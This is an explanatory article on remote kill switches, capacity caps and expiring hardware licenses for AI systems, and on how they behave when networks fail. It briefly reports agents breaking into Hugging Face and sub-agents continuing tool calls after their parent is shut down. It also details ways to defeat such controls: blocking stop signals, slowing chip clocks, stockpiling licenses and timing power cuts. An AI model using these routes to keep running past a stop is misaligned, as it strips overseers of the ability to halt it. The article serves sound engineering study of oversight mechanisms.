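# Remote capacity caps and kill switches for AI systems when the network fails

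## What a remote limit is and what a lost connection does to it

A remote limit is a restriction on an AI system's operation that someone elsewhere sets and sends to the system over a network. Suppose a company runs a large language model on 10,000 chips in a rented data centre. Its engineers, in an office several hundred kilometres away, can reduce the number of chips the model may use or switch it off. Then the connection that carries these instructions fails. The chips still have power, and the model can continue the jobs that arrived before the fault because they need nothing more from outside. Whether it keeps running depends on what the people who built the limit chose to have happen when the connection is lost.

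A remote limit has three parts. The authority is the party or server that decides the limit, the enforcement point is the hardware or software that applies it where the AI system runs, and the control channel connects the two. In the example the developer is the authority, but a cloud provider, a regulator or a group whose members must agree could take that role. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, points out that the organisation with technical control over a switch may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The US government acted as an authority in 2026, when it used an export control order to make the developer Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Mythos and Fable. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic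 could not separate US users from the rest, so it disabled access for everyone.

Remote limits come in two forms. A capacity cap limits how much an AI system may run, which can be measured in chips, operations, requests per second or running copies. A mobile operator applies a similar cap when it slows a customer's data connection after the monthly allowance runs out. A kill switch stops the system altogether, as an emergency button stops a factory machine. Feldgoise and colleagues make a similar comparison with refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

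The factory comparison is imperfect because the button sits beside the machine on a short wire, and the person who presses it sees the machine stop. A remote kill switch needs the network both to deliver the order and to confirm that the system has stopped. A cap depends on the network in the same way, and for most purposes one can treat a kill switch as a cap of zero.

### Why silence is ambiguous

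When messages from the authority stop arriving, nothing at the enforcement point shows why. A digger may have cut a cable, the authority's server may have crashed, or the authority may be working normally and have refused permission to continue. Somebody may also have cut the line on purpose to keep an order from getting through. These causes call for different responses. Stopping the model probably helps nobody if a digger cut the cable, but it is what the authority would want if an intruder cut it to keep a stolen model running.

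*A Note on Distributed Computing*, a 1994 paper by Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems, described this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. It argued that programs spread over several machines are fundamentally different from programs on one machine. On a single machine, a failure either takes everything down or leaves something, such as the operating system, that can detect it. Across a network, no common agent can determine which component has failed and inform the others. According to the paper, a failed link is indistinguishable from a failed processor on the other side of it.

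A digital signature lets the enforcement point verify that a message came from the authority, which makes permission hard to forge, but it can't show why a message failed to arrive. The authority could also send signed refusals, which would let the enforcement point distinguish a refusal from a broken cable while the channel worked. But an attacker who controls the channel could discard the refusals, and the enforcement point would again receive nothing. A second cable or a satellite link makes accidental silence rarer, so an accident becomes a less likely explanation when no message arrives, but the enforcement point still can't be sure of the cause.

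The authority has a similar problem, because if it sends a stop order and gets no reply, it cannot tell whether the model has stopped. Waldo and colleagues give the example of a program that tells a remote server to delete a name and loses the connection before the reply. The server may already have deleted the name. If the program repeats the request and another user has meanwhile added the same name again, the repeat deletes the new entry. Repeating a stop order does little harm, but if an enforcement point receives two copies of an order to halve capacity, it will cut capacity to a quarter. A cap is therefore safer as an absolute number than as a proportion.

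A late message looks the same as a lost one until it arrives, so every design needs a waiting period after which the enforcement point treats silence as a lost connection.

### What the system can do when the channel goes quiet

Because the enforcement point cannot work out the cause, the designer has to fix its response in advance. A design fails open if the system keeps running when the control channel is lost. It fails closed if the system stops, either at once or after a grace period, the time for which the system may go on running without contact. The words work as they do for a valve, where "open" lets the flow continue. (Readers used to electrical circuits should take care, since an open switch there stops the current.)

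Several recent designs for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement, fail closed. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a control system for agents in regulated settings such as hospitals. It validates the agent's policy once per fixed interval, 60 seconds in the medical example, and halts the agent if a network break outlasts the interval. Sharma justifies this with the CAP theorem from computer science, which implies that when parts of a system lose contact, the designer must give up either agreement between the parts or the guarantee that each part keeps answering. Sharma gives up the guarantee of an answer, arguing that in safety-critical settings halting is "strictly preferable" to acting on a stale policy. A formal check of the design, on a small model with 324 distinct states, found no route to a forbidden action, but it did not measure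 how a halt would affect a ward that has come to rely on the agent.

*Faramesh* (2026), another design for controlling agents, makes each action wait for explicit permission from a decision server. If the server crashes, answers too late or loses contact, the action is denied by default, so the system doesn't have to distinguish between these failures. An expiring permit produces the same behaviour in hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose expiry because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in an unknown place.

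After an outage on 12 June 2025, Google chose the opposite default for Service Control, the software that checks requests to its cloud services against customers' quotas, which are effectively capacity caps. In the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, Google traced the fault to a new quota check that lacked proper error handling, in code that had never run during the rollout. The repairs Google promised, in a text that the software company Ventrata reposted for its own customers, included redesigning Service Control to fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. The fault was in the enforcement software rather than a connection, but a lost connection requires the same choice of default. Failing open makes sense for a commercial quota because a customer who briefly exceeds an allowance does far less harm than a worldwide outage.

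A kill switch offers only these two responses. A cap allows two more, which lie between them.

The enforcement point can keep the last cap it received. Process engineers have long built valves that work this way. *AutoQuiz*, from the International Society of Automation (ISA), uses the terms "fail last" and "fail in place" for a valve that stays where it was when the failure occurred. In the opening example, the model would stay at 10,000 chips if that was the last cap to arrive. This keeps the authority's most recent decision in force, which is sensible for an hour but harder to defend after a week.

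The other possibility is to drop to a fallback level, a reduced capacity that the authority has fixed in advance. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a related term, *fail soft*, which means selectively terminating non-essential functions when a failure occurs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) applies a similar idea to the control software of a data centre. When that software loses the simulation it uses to check its decisions, it permits only actions that do not increase power draw, move workloads or change network routes.

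The usefulness of a fallback level depends on what the limit is for. A chatbot service running at a fifth of its capacity can still serve its most important customers. But if the limit is meant to stop an agent from breaking into other people's computers, a fifth of the capacity may be enough for the agent to continue.

### Why "fail-safe" does not settle the matter

People who ask for a kill switch often ask for it to be fail-safe, but that word doesn't specify which of these responses they want. A valve's failsafe position can be closed, open, or locked in its last position, according to the ISA quiz for engineers. A valve on a heater's fuel line should close when its signal fails, as the training site HardHat Engineer explains, but a valve on a cooling line usually should not.

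Computer security has the same difficulty and uses two terms for it, both defined by NIST. A system that *fails safe* shuts down its functions in a way that prevents damage to data, property and life, though the failure might still compromise security. A system that *fails secure* preserves its secure state, though the failure might still damage something. These aims can conflict for an AI system behind a remote limit, because stopping the system protects the limit but can hurt anyone depending on it at the time.

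A small version of this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that they generally stop and ask for help when unsure. He attributed the trouble to operational management and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars.

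Stopping is a reasonable default when one car cannot resolve a situation by itself. But Waymo operated about 1,000 cars in the city, and the power cut put many of them in the same situation on the same evening. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also took down mobile networks, and raises the possibility that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake or a fire. Waymo attributes the delays to its backlog of requests, but a car waiting at a junction stays stopped whether the answer is held up in a queue or lost in transmission.

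### The two errors

If we consider only the two simple responses to an outage, running and stopping, there are four cases, depending on whether the authority would have wanted a limit during the outage.

| | The system ran | The system stopped |
|---|---|---|
| **A limit was needed during the outage** | Missed limit: the system did what the authority would have prevented | No error |
| **No limit was needed** | No error | Needless stop: users lost the system for no gain in safety |

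A design that fails open (left-hand column) never causes a needless stop, but it misses the limit every time one is needed. A design that fails closed (right-hand column) always applies a needed limit once its grace period ends, but it also stops the system when no limit is needed. No default prevents both errors, because the enforcement point has to respond without knowing whether a limit is needed.

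The number of actions a system can take past a missed limit grows with its speed and the length of the outage. Sharma gives a formula for the related case of slow policy updates: the number of actions taken under an outdated policy equals the rate of action multiplied by the delay. If 5,000 medical agents each make 100 recommendations an hour, a 14-day delay allows 168 million recommendations. This counts every action in the period, and most would presumably be harmless, so it is better treated as an upper bound on the damage than as an estimate of it. By the same formula, a 60-second grace period allows about 8,300 recommendations. Petrie suggests permits that last for days, to leave time to restore communication by other routes. At the same rate, such a permit would allow 12 million recommendations a day.

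There is no simple formula for the harm a needless stop does, because it depends on who was using the system. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows built on a model could be disrupted overnight if the model suddenly became unavailable.

With a cap, both errors, a missed limit and a needless stop, can be partial. Suppose the opening example's outage lasts six hours, the last cap was 10,000 chips and the fallback level is 2,000. If the authority would have cut the model to 1,000 chips, keeping the last cap overshoots by 54,000 chip-hours (one chip running for one hour), and the fallback level overshoots by 6,000. If the authority would have left the cap alone, keeping it loses no work, the fallback level loses 48,000 chip-hours of useful work and a full stop loses 60,000. The fallback level therefore avoids most of the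 overshoot when a cut was needed, but loses most of the work that a full stop would lose when no cut was needed.

Until 2026 these were mainly questions for engineers. In July of that year OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that members of Congress had a bill within days of the disclosure, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow their models. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) write that an order to shut down a data centre might fail, for example, because its operator is "unwilling, unreachable, or compromised".

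## Stop orders and expiring permits

A stop order, a message telling a system to shut down, has no effect until it arrives and something at the other end acts on it. A remote limit that depends on stop orders therefore fails open, meaning that the system keeps running during a network outage, even if the designer never considered outages.

The alternative to a stop order is to let the system run only while it holds a valid permit. The authority issues the permit, a signed permission to run for a set time or a set amount of work, and the enforcement point stops the system when the permit runs out. If the control channel fails, no new permit arrives and the system stops without an order, so the design fails closed. Engineers call this a dead-man's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. Papers on AI chips call the permit a license, and papers on distributed systems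 call it a lease.

Petrie argued for permits because no "off" signal can reliably reach hidden chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which Petrie wrote with Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, extends the argument to chips in known locations. A chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block a stop signal, so the report says the only reliable remote off-switch is a license that the authority can decline to renew. That is right when the authority wants to stop the owner. A company that wants to switch off its own model in a rented data centre usually has nobody blocking the signal, and a stop order will work faster.

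A permit also works on chips that nobody can find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals for controlling AI chips, notes that an authority can withhold the license signal from chips diverted to a forbidden country. The authority has to know which chips are missing, but not where they went.

### The permit cycle

Suppose a regulator issues the permits for the 10,000 chips in the opening example. Each enforcement point first requests a permit by generating a nonce, a number it uses only once, and sending it to the regulator. In Petrie's chip design, the nonce is a random 128-bit number. Even after 36 trillion permits, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>. The request usually passes through the owner's computers, which the design treats as untrusted.

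The regulator then decides whether to issue a permit, and might check whether the developer has passed an audit or whether the chips are where they are supposed to be. If it approves, it signs a permit that includes the nonce and states how much the chips may run. If it doesn't approve, it can send nothing.

When a permit arrives, the enforcement point checks the signature against a built-in public key and checks that the permit matches its own request. The nonce prevents an owner from recording one valid permit and reusing it every day. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes an earlier design that numbers the licenses instead. The chip rejects any license whose number is not higher than the last one it used. This lets an owner collect licenses in advance, but it requires memory on the chip that the owner can't rewrite. For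 chips without such memory, Petrie proposed including random data in each request, which serves as a nonce.

A valid permit starts a countdown, and the enforcement point requests the next permit well before the countdown ends. The permit's term should run from the moment the request went out. Otherwise, an owner could gain a day by holding a permit back for a day before delivering it. A renewal should replace the remaining time, not add to it. If a ten-minute permit arrives every two minutes and each one adds ten minutes, the system has 50 minutes of credit after the first ten. In Petrie's chips a license does add to the allowance, so the authority must not issue licenses faster than the chips use them up. In a 2024 paper, Petrie recognises that owners could stockpile licenses and suggests that regulators require evidence from the chip that it has used its old licenses before they issue more.

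If no renewal arrives, the permit expires. Petrie's circuits halt the logic they control as soon as the allowance reaches zero. Software in the middle of a task needs a more orderly halt, in which the enforcement point accepts no new jobs, lets short ones finish, saves the state of the rest and then stops the system. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that what withdrawing permission can still prevent depends on how far an operation has progressed. Nobody can recall information that an agent has already delivered. If an agent has submitted a purchase and lost contact before the confirmation came back, the paper would have the workflow record the request, its unknown outcome and the authorization behind it, so that later decisions can allow for a purchase that may have gone through. The halt also needs a deadline, because a job that is always allowed to finish could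 keep running without a permit.

A chip could keep running under tighter limits after its license expires. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes "baseline rulesets", simple and restrictive rules that the chip would revert to and enforce itself. They might allow any workload on a small cluster, or one particular model that the authorities have already approved. Nobody can easily force owners to update a baseline ruleset, however, so a loophole in it may stay open for as long as the chip works.

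### Leases

Expiring permits might now limit AI systems, but Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed them in *Leases* for computers that share files. A workstation of that period fetched a file from a central server and kept a copy to avoid fetching it again. If somebody else then changed the file, the copy was out of date.

Existing systems dealt with this in two main ways. Some checked with the server each time they opened a file, which was safe but put a heavy load on the server. Others relied on the server to notify every workstation that held a copy. This put much less load on the server, but a workstation that the server couldn't reach kept using the old version. The Andrew file system had moved from checking to notification, and it reduced this problem by having workstations contact the server every ten minutes.

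With a lease, a file server promises a workstation that for a fixed term, say ten seconds, nobody will change a file without the workstation's approval. During that term, the workstation can use its copy without asking the server. Before changing the file, the server asks each leaseholder for approval. If one doesn't answer, the server waits for that lease to expire and then makes the change. Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease would reduce checking traffic to a tenth of what it would be with a check at every read, and that total server traffic would be 4.5% higher than with a lease that never expired. Their measurements came from one workstation recompiling one program, so the exact percentages may not apply to other uses.

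Once the term is over, the server can also safely treat the workstation as no longer relying on its copy, even though no message has arrived. Similarly, an authority that has stopped issuing permits knows, after waiting long enough, that the AI system has stopped. If it had instead sent a stop order and received no reply, it could not tell whether the system had stopped.

Expiring permits depend on accurate clocks. Gray and Cheriton identify two dangerous errors, a fast server clock and a slow workstation clock, because in both cases the server treats a lease as expired while the workstation is still using it. The opposite errors cause only extra traffic. For AI permits, a slow clock at the enforcement point lets the system run past its permit's expiry, and a fast one stops it early. Permits are harder than leases for two reasons. Gray and Cheriton assumed that clocks fail only by accident,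 but the owner of a chip may have a reason to slow its clock. An expired lease also barely disrupts a workstation while the server is reachable, because the workstation can request another, whereas an AI service stops when its permit expires.

### How late a stop can be, and how long an outage can last

Let L be the length of a permit and R the interval between renewals. Let r be the largest fraction by which the enforcement point's clock can be wrong, and d the time the system needs to halt.

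For the authority, the worst moment to change its mind is just after it has granted a renewal. The system then holds a fresh permit and can run for the whole of L. If its clock is slow by the fraction r, a period of L on that clock takes about L(1 + r) in real time. Halting takes a further d. The longest delay before a stop takes effect is therefore about

L(1 + r) + d.

For the users, the worst moment for an outage to begin is just before a renewal. The current permit is then already R old, and L − R of it remains. The system is sure to survive any outage shorter than

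L − R.

With a clock error of 1%, a 10-minute permit can last 10 minutes and 6 seconds in real time. If the system takes 30 seconds to halt, the stop takes effect after at most 10 minutes and 36 seconds. If the enforcement point renews the permit every 2 minutes and retries every few seconds after a failed renewal, the system is guaranteed to survive an outage of 8 minutes, before allowing for clock error. If it retried only every 2 minutes, the guarantee would fall to 6 minutes, because an outage could end just after one attempt and the permit could expire before the next. A clock that runs 1% fast shortens either guarantee by 6 seconds.

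Subtracting the second bound from the first gives R + rL + d, which is 2 minutes and 36 seconds in the example. A designer can reduce this gap by renewing more often, using a better clock or halting faster. But none of the three terms can be negative, so the guaranteed stopping time can never be shorter than the longest outage that the system is sure to survive. For example, a system that is sure to keep running through an eight-hour outage can also run for at least eight hours after the authority wants it to stop.

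The table gives both bounds for four permit lengths. As in the example, each permit renews after a fifth of its length, and the clock error and halting time are unchanged.

| Permit length | Renewal interval | Longest delay before a stop | Outage surely survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 12 seconds | 1 minute 31 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 1 hour | 12 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute | 48 minutes |
| 1 day | 4 hours 48 minutes | 24 hours 15 minutes | 19 hours 12 minutes |
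| 1 week | 33 hours 36 minutes | 7 days 1 hour 41 minutes | 5 days 14 hours |

The halting time makes up a third of the delay for the one-minute permit and hardly matters for the others. Clock error matters most for the one-week permit, which it extends by more than an hour and a half. A clock that has not been tampered with has an error far below 1%. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the drift of ordinary quartz as 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. At that rate, the one-week permit would overrun by about 12 seconds. The sensible permit length for a system depends partly on how long its outages last, which a later section examines.

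Deochake built and tested a design near the top of the table for agents that launch sub-agents, which often keep working after an operator shuts down the parent. The parent sends out a signed "heartbeat" every 10 seconds, and services accept a sub-agent's requests only if they carry a heartbeat no more than 30 seconds old. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and sub-agents are guaranteed to lose access within the maximum age plus one interval plus the clock error. The extra interval is included because services measure age in whole intervals. With perfect clocks the limit is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured a delay of 39.2 seconds.

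In a trial with five sub-agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Deochake killed the parent agent and counted the tool calls the sub-agents made afterward. With ordinary access tokens, which are valid for an hour, they made 175 more calls in about 45 seconds, and the tokens still had most of the hour left. With heartbeats on a shorter setting, they made 48 calls in 12 seconds and then none. The service that a sub-agent calls enforces the cutoff, so the sub-agents lose access to files and databases, but the design doesn't switch off the computers they run on.

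The same paper measured how often short permits make services reject legitimate requests. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats at random, the rejection rate was 1.11% with a maximum age of 10 seconds and 0.15% with a maximum age of 30 seconds. Scattered losses like these are easier to handle because the next heartbeat probably arrives. A cut cable stops every heartbeat until someone repairs it, so a service can keep running only as long as its permit lasts.

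### Counting time or counting work

A permit can also run out after a certain amount of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a budget of floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that make up AI training, after which a chip's user has to apply for more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows permits to be measured in either time or operations. It also says that someone could carry the license to the chip on a physical drive, so the control channel need not be a network connection, although permits delivered this way would have to last a long time.

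By Sharma's formula, a system with a time-limited permit can do more after the authority withdraws permission if it speeds up. Parakhin (2026) proves in *The Bureaucracy of Speed* that a permit for n operations allows at most n more after withdrawal, however fast the agent works. In a simulation, an agent performed 100 operations per tick, the simulation's unit of time, and the authority withdrew permission at the start. The agent carried out 6,000 unauthorized operations with a 60-tick permit, but only 50 with a 50-operation permit.

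Parakhin presents this as a 120-fold reduction, but most of the reduction comes from choosing a much smaller permit. At 100 operations per tick, 50 operations last half a tick, and a time permit of half a tick would also have allowed only 50. An agent with the counted permit could keep working through an outage of less than half a tick, compared with nearly 60 ticks under the original time permit. The main advantage of the counted permit is that its limit holds when the agent's speed changes. A one-hour permit given to a system making 100 calls an hour would allow 100,000 calls if the system sped up to that hourly rate.

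Small permits also slow agents down. Parakhin puts the overhead of the 50-operation permit at 2%, since one operation in fifty triggers a renewal. But if a renewal takes a tick, as the paper assumes, an agent this fast would work for half a tick and then wait a full tick, unless it requested the next permit early. A compromised agent with 50 operations left could also choose the 50 most harmful ones, because, as Parakhin concedes, the permit limits the number of operations and not the harm they do.

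A permit for 50 operations also has no deadline, so an idle system could keep it for a year and then use it. The authority would lose the main benefit of a lease, which is knowing that the system will have stopped by a certain time.

A time permit needs a trusted clock that the owner can't slow down or set back, and a work permit needs a trusted counter that registers every operation and that nobody can reset. Petrie's 2024 paper considers owners who tamper with the wires feeding the meter or find ways to use the chip that avoid the check. It suggests giving the chip several meters to compare and having it discard its remaining budget if they disagree.

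In that paper, Petrie chose to count clock cycles, the pulses that pace a chip's work. All AI chips can count them, and the count tracks time in use closely enough for a regulator to write rules around it. The paper's example license covers 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or just under six days at two billion cycles a second. Slowing the chip's clock makes the license last longer, but the owner gains little because the chip does less computing per day.

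Losing power is a problem for any of these meters. Both of Petrie's designs discard what is left of a license when the chip switches off, because storing the balance would require secure memory. In the 2025 design, the allowance then starts at zero, so a power cut that also takes down the network would leave chips unable to restart, even if they had days of permission left. The outage bound of L − R therefore holds only while the power stays on. The 2024 design can store spare licenses for a restart, but each spare lengthens the time the chip can run after the authority withdraws permission.

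A permit can carry both a time limit and a work limit, for example ten minutes or 50,000 operations, whichever comes first. The authority then knows that the system must have stopped once the ten minutes are up, and the work limit caps how much a fast system can do before then.

### Using a stop order and a permit together

When the channel is working, an expiring permit takes longer to stop a system than a stop order does. In the ten-minute example, an authority that only withholds renewals may wait more than ten minutes for the system to stop, though a stop order could have reached it in a second. But if the channel is broken, a stop order puts no limit on how long the system keeps running. A good design therefore includes both mechanisms, so that the permit still expires if a stop order can't get through.

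Gray and Cheriton's server already worked this way. It asked the leaseholder first and waited for the lease to expire only if no answer came. Deochake's design likewise has a special final heartbeat that tells sub-agents to shut down in an orderly way, if the network can deliver it. In Parakhin's simulation, a stop order that took 5 ticks to arrive allowed 500 unauthorized operations, a twelfth as many as the 60-tick permit. But Parakhin also warns that an authority that waits for every agent to confirm will either hang or fail open when one agent is offline. With an expiring permit, the authority has to wait only until the permit runs out.

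The authority should stop renewing permits before it sends the stop order, since otherwise a renewal already on its way could restart the system. When the enforcement point receives the order, it should cancel the current permit and discard any open nonce, so that a permit the authority signed a moment earlier is no longer valid.

In the running example, suppose the authority orders all 10,000 chips to stop and the order takes a second to arrive. Within 31 seconds, 9,900 chips stop and confirm that they have. The other 100 send nothing, but the authority knows that any still running will stop within 10 minutes and 36 seconds of the order, if their enforcement points work and nobody has tampered with their clocks. Without expiring permits, it would have to send someone to check whether those 100 had stopped.

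The safe length of a permit depends on why the channel might fail. If the channel is down for one hour in a thousand, for reasons unrelated to the system's behaviour, a stop order will get through 999 times out of 1,000. The permit's expiry is then needed only in the rare case that a stop order coincides with an outage, and the authority can let the permit last a day or more. If the party that wants the system to keep running can also cut the channel, it will do so exactly when the authority sends the order. The stop order then adds no protection, and the authority has to choose a permit length assuming that the system will run until the permit expires.

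## Off-switches built into AI chips

An owner who wants to keep an AI system running without a permit will first try to change the software that checks for one, because anyone who controls a computer can change its software. Researchers have therefore proposed moving the check into the AI chip, where it also stays if somebody steals the chip or smuggles it abroad.

Offline licensing is a proposal to build the expiring permit into the hardware. The chip can stay offline because its owner can obtain each license, a small signed file, by any route and then load it. Petrie turned the idea into a detailed design in 2024 and credits it to two reports from January of that year, one led by Onni Aarne and the other by Gabriel Kulp.

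### Licensing by firmware

Petrie's 2024 design puts the check in firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and runs its basic functions. A manufacturer can update firmware on chips it has already sold, so this was the quickest way to deploy an off-switch.

A license states which chip it is for, how many clock cycles that chip may run, and the license's serial number. The regulator signs the licenses and decides who gets them. Petrie suggests that the chip's manufacturer could then distribute them from its existing servers, so the regulator wouldn't have to run much infrastructure.

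When the chip powers up, it first goes through secure boot, a check that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It then looks in its memory for a license and checks that

- the license names this chip,
- its serial number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before,
- the allowance is reasonable (a negative number, for example, would fail), and
- the signature matches the regulator's public key.

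The public key is part of the firmware, so an owner who replaced it would invalidate the manufacturer's signature and the chip would not start. If a license passes the check, the chip records the license's serial number as used, adds the license's cycles to a usage meter and begins normal work. If no license passes, the chip reports an error, requests a license and does no computing.

The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license, repeating the start-up checks. Petrie's sample license of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts about 6.8 days at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a slightly slower rate than in the earlier example.

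Numbered licenses require protected memory. One option is eFuses, microscopic fuses that a chip can burn but nobody can restore. Chips already use them to prevent owners from going back to older firmware, but Petrie estimates that only tens or hundreds may be free. If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 100 free fuses needs licenses of at least 18 days to run continuously for five years. The 6.8-day license would take 268 fuses. A shortage of fuses could therefore force the regulator to issue longer licenses and wait longer for a chip to stop.

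### Thousands of small locks

In the firmware design, one check controls the whole chip, so an attacker who defeats that check disables the off-switch. Petrie's 2025 design replaces the single check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread through the chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licenses and keeps its own allowance, which falls by one with every operation it permits.

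Each block also performs a small function the chip needs, such as switching data left or right depending on the first digit of an address. When the block's allowance reaches zero, that function stops working and the chip's results are wrong. Petrie observes that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where a defender has to close every gap and an attacker needs only one. To use an unlicensed chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they perform.

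The blocks would take up little of the chip. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and at four transistors a gate, a whole block has fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion. Even 10,000 blocks would add fewer than 400 million transistors, or under 0.5%. The design work might be a bigger burden than the extra transistors, since Petrie expects that thousands of blocks could complicate the chip's physical layout, and a flaw in them could lock out customers with valid licenses.

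Every block needs its own licenses, so the authority would have to issue a great many. To show that nonces would practically never repeat, Petrie assumed a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, and 10,000 blocks per chip would require ten times as many. The firmware design would need fewer than two licenses a second for the same million chips, because each chip uses one every 6.8 days.

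Enough servers could presumably sign 23,000 licenses a second, but chips would depend on those servers day and night, and the signing keys have to stay in protected hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open problem how a licensing scheme could verify licenses across hundreds of thousands of chips. Issuing weekly licenses would cut the load to about 1,650 a second, but a chip could then run for up to a week after the authority wanted it to stop.

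### When the network fails

Petrie's licenses last several days, which leaves time during an outage to restore contact by satellite link or hand-carried storage devices.

A backup satellite link could keep the model's chips licensed even if it were far too slow for the model's ordinary traffic. The nonces from one chip total about 10 kilobytes, so the 10,000 chips in the running example would send 100 megabytes, which takes 80 seconds at 10 megabits a second. The licenses sent back would be larger, because a signature is longer than a nonce, but they would still arrive within minutes.

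Carrying licenses by hand takes a round trip, because each license is issued for a particular nonce, which the courier must first take to the regulator or to a working connection. If the nearest connection is a day's drive from the data centre, the trip takes two days, and the staff also need time to notice the fault and collect the nonces. A one-day license would therefore be too short, but a three-day license would probably be long enough. The firmware design needs only the return journey, because its licenses refer to a chip's permanent identity number, which the owner can send to the regulator once, by email if necessary.

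Some data centres have no outside connection, for security. The firmware design suits them better, because their operators may not want to send out 10 kilobytes of random-looking data, which could hide stolen information, each time a chip needs a license.

In the embedded design, each new license adds to the remaining allowance, which creates another problem for licenses that last for days. To keep the reserve at three days, the authority would have to issue a three-day license at start-up and then a half-day license every 12 hours. But a nonce is a random number, so the authority can't tell from it whether a block has just started, and an owner could falsely claim a restart to get another three-day license.

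Having each new license replace whatever allowance remained would be simpler. By the formulas in the previous section, chips with three-day licenses renewed every 12 hours would keep running through any outage of up to two and a half days, and the authority would wait at most about three days for them to stop.

### Restarting after a power cut

In the embedded design, a chip's allowance resets to zero when the chip loses power, so a chip with three days of permission left loses all of it in a one-second power cut.

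If the network is working, a single data centre can recover quickly. The 10,000 chips in the running example would need 10 million licenses. An authority that signs 23,000 licenses a second could supply them in about seven minutes if it served nobody else. If the network is down, the chips stay off until someone restores contact or a courier makes the round trip.

If all million chips restarted at once, perhaps after a faulty update, they would need a billion licenses. Issuing them at the same rate would take 12 hours, so some owners would wait half a day even though their own power and network were working. To avoid that delay, the authority would need far more capacity than its average load requires.

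Owners cannot prepare for this by keeping a license in reserve, because each block generates a new random nonce after the power returns. Petrie also describes a block without a random number generator, which forms its nonce from its identity number and a count of the licenses it has used. It stores the count in antifuses, which are bits of memory that can be written only once. The next nonce is predictable, so an authority could sign a license for the next restart in advance and the data centre could store it. Petrie allows 2,000 antifuse bits for five years of daily licenses, which need 1,825, so about 175 would be left for restarts.

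Frequent power cuts are also a security problem for another of Petrie's variants, which uses no cryptography. The block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, and a valid license has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. Petrie expects about 100 licenses over five years if the chip seldom resets, 60 of them monthly renewals. Those 100 licenses would expose up to half the secret, and an attacker who then tried one guess a second would need about a year to forge a license. A chip that also lost power every month would reach 100 licenses after a little over four years.

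The firmware design handles a restart better, because a chip with a spare license in memory can load it and keep running without contacting anyone. The chip still loses the rest of its current license, which could be almost 6.8 days of computing.

A chip could also store its remaining allowance. O'Gara and colleagues describe monotonic counters, which only count upward and keep their value when the power is off. Saving the count after every operation would be slow and would wear out the memory, so they suggest saving it about once an hour and using a capacitor with enough charge to save the final value when the power fails. The design has to guard against an owner who cuts the power at a carefully chosen moment so that some use goes unrecorded. Without a capacitor, the chip could round its count up at every start, so that cutting the power never gives the owner extra use.

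A counter like this would solve most of the restart problem in the firmware design, which needs only one counter per chip, but the embedded design would need protected, rewritable memory in thousands of blocks. Antifuses wouldn't help, because a block could not burn one for every operation.

### What a stock of licenses buys

Petrie (2024) recommends that chips store several licenses to avoid needless interruptions, but lists stockpiling licenses among the attacks on the system. Both points are right, because honest and dishonest owners would use the same stored licenses. The table shows how long a chip in continuous use can run on spare 6.8-day licenses. The figures in the outage column apply only if the power stays on.

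| Spare licenses | Outage surely survived | Longest run after the regulator stops issuing | Restarts without contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 6.8 days | 0 |
| 1 | 6.8 days | 13.6 days | 1 |
| 4 | 27 days | 34 days | 4 |
| 9 | 61 days | 68 days | 9 |

Without a spare license, a chip stops at once if an outage begins just as its current license runs out. Each spare lets the chip survive an outage 6.8 days longer, but also lets it run 6.8 days longer against the regulator's wishes. A thief who took a chip and four spares could use it for about a month.

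Like other permits that count work, these licenses carry no date, so an owner could also save them for months before using them. An expiry date would prevent that, but the chip would need a trusted clock that kept time even without power. If the regulator instead requires the evidence of use that Petrie suggests, it can fix the number of spare licenses at, say, one or four, and know how long a chip could keep running at most.

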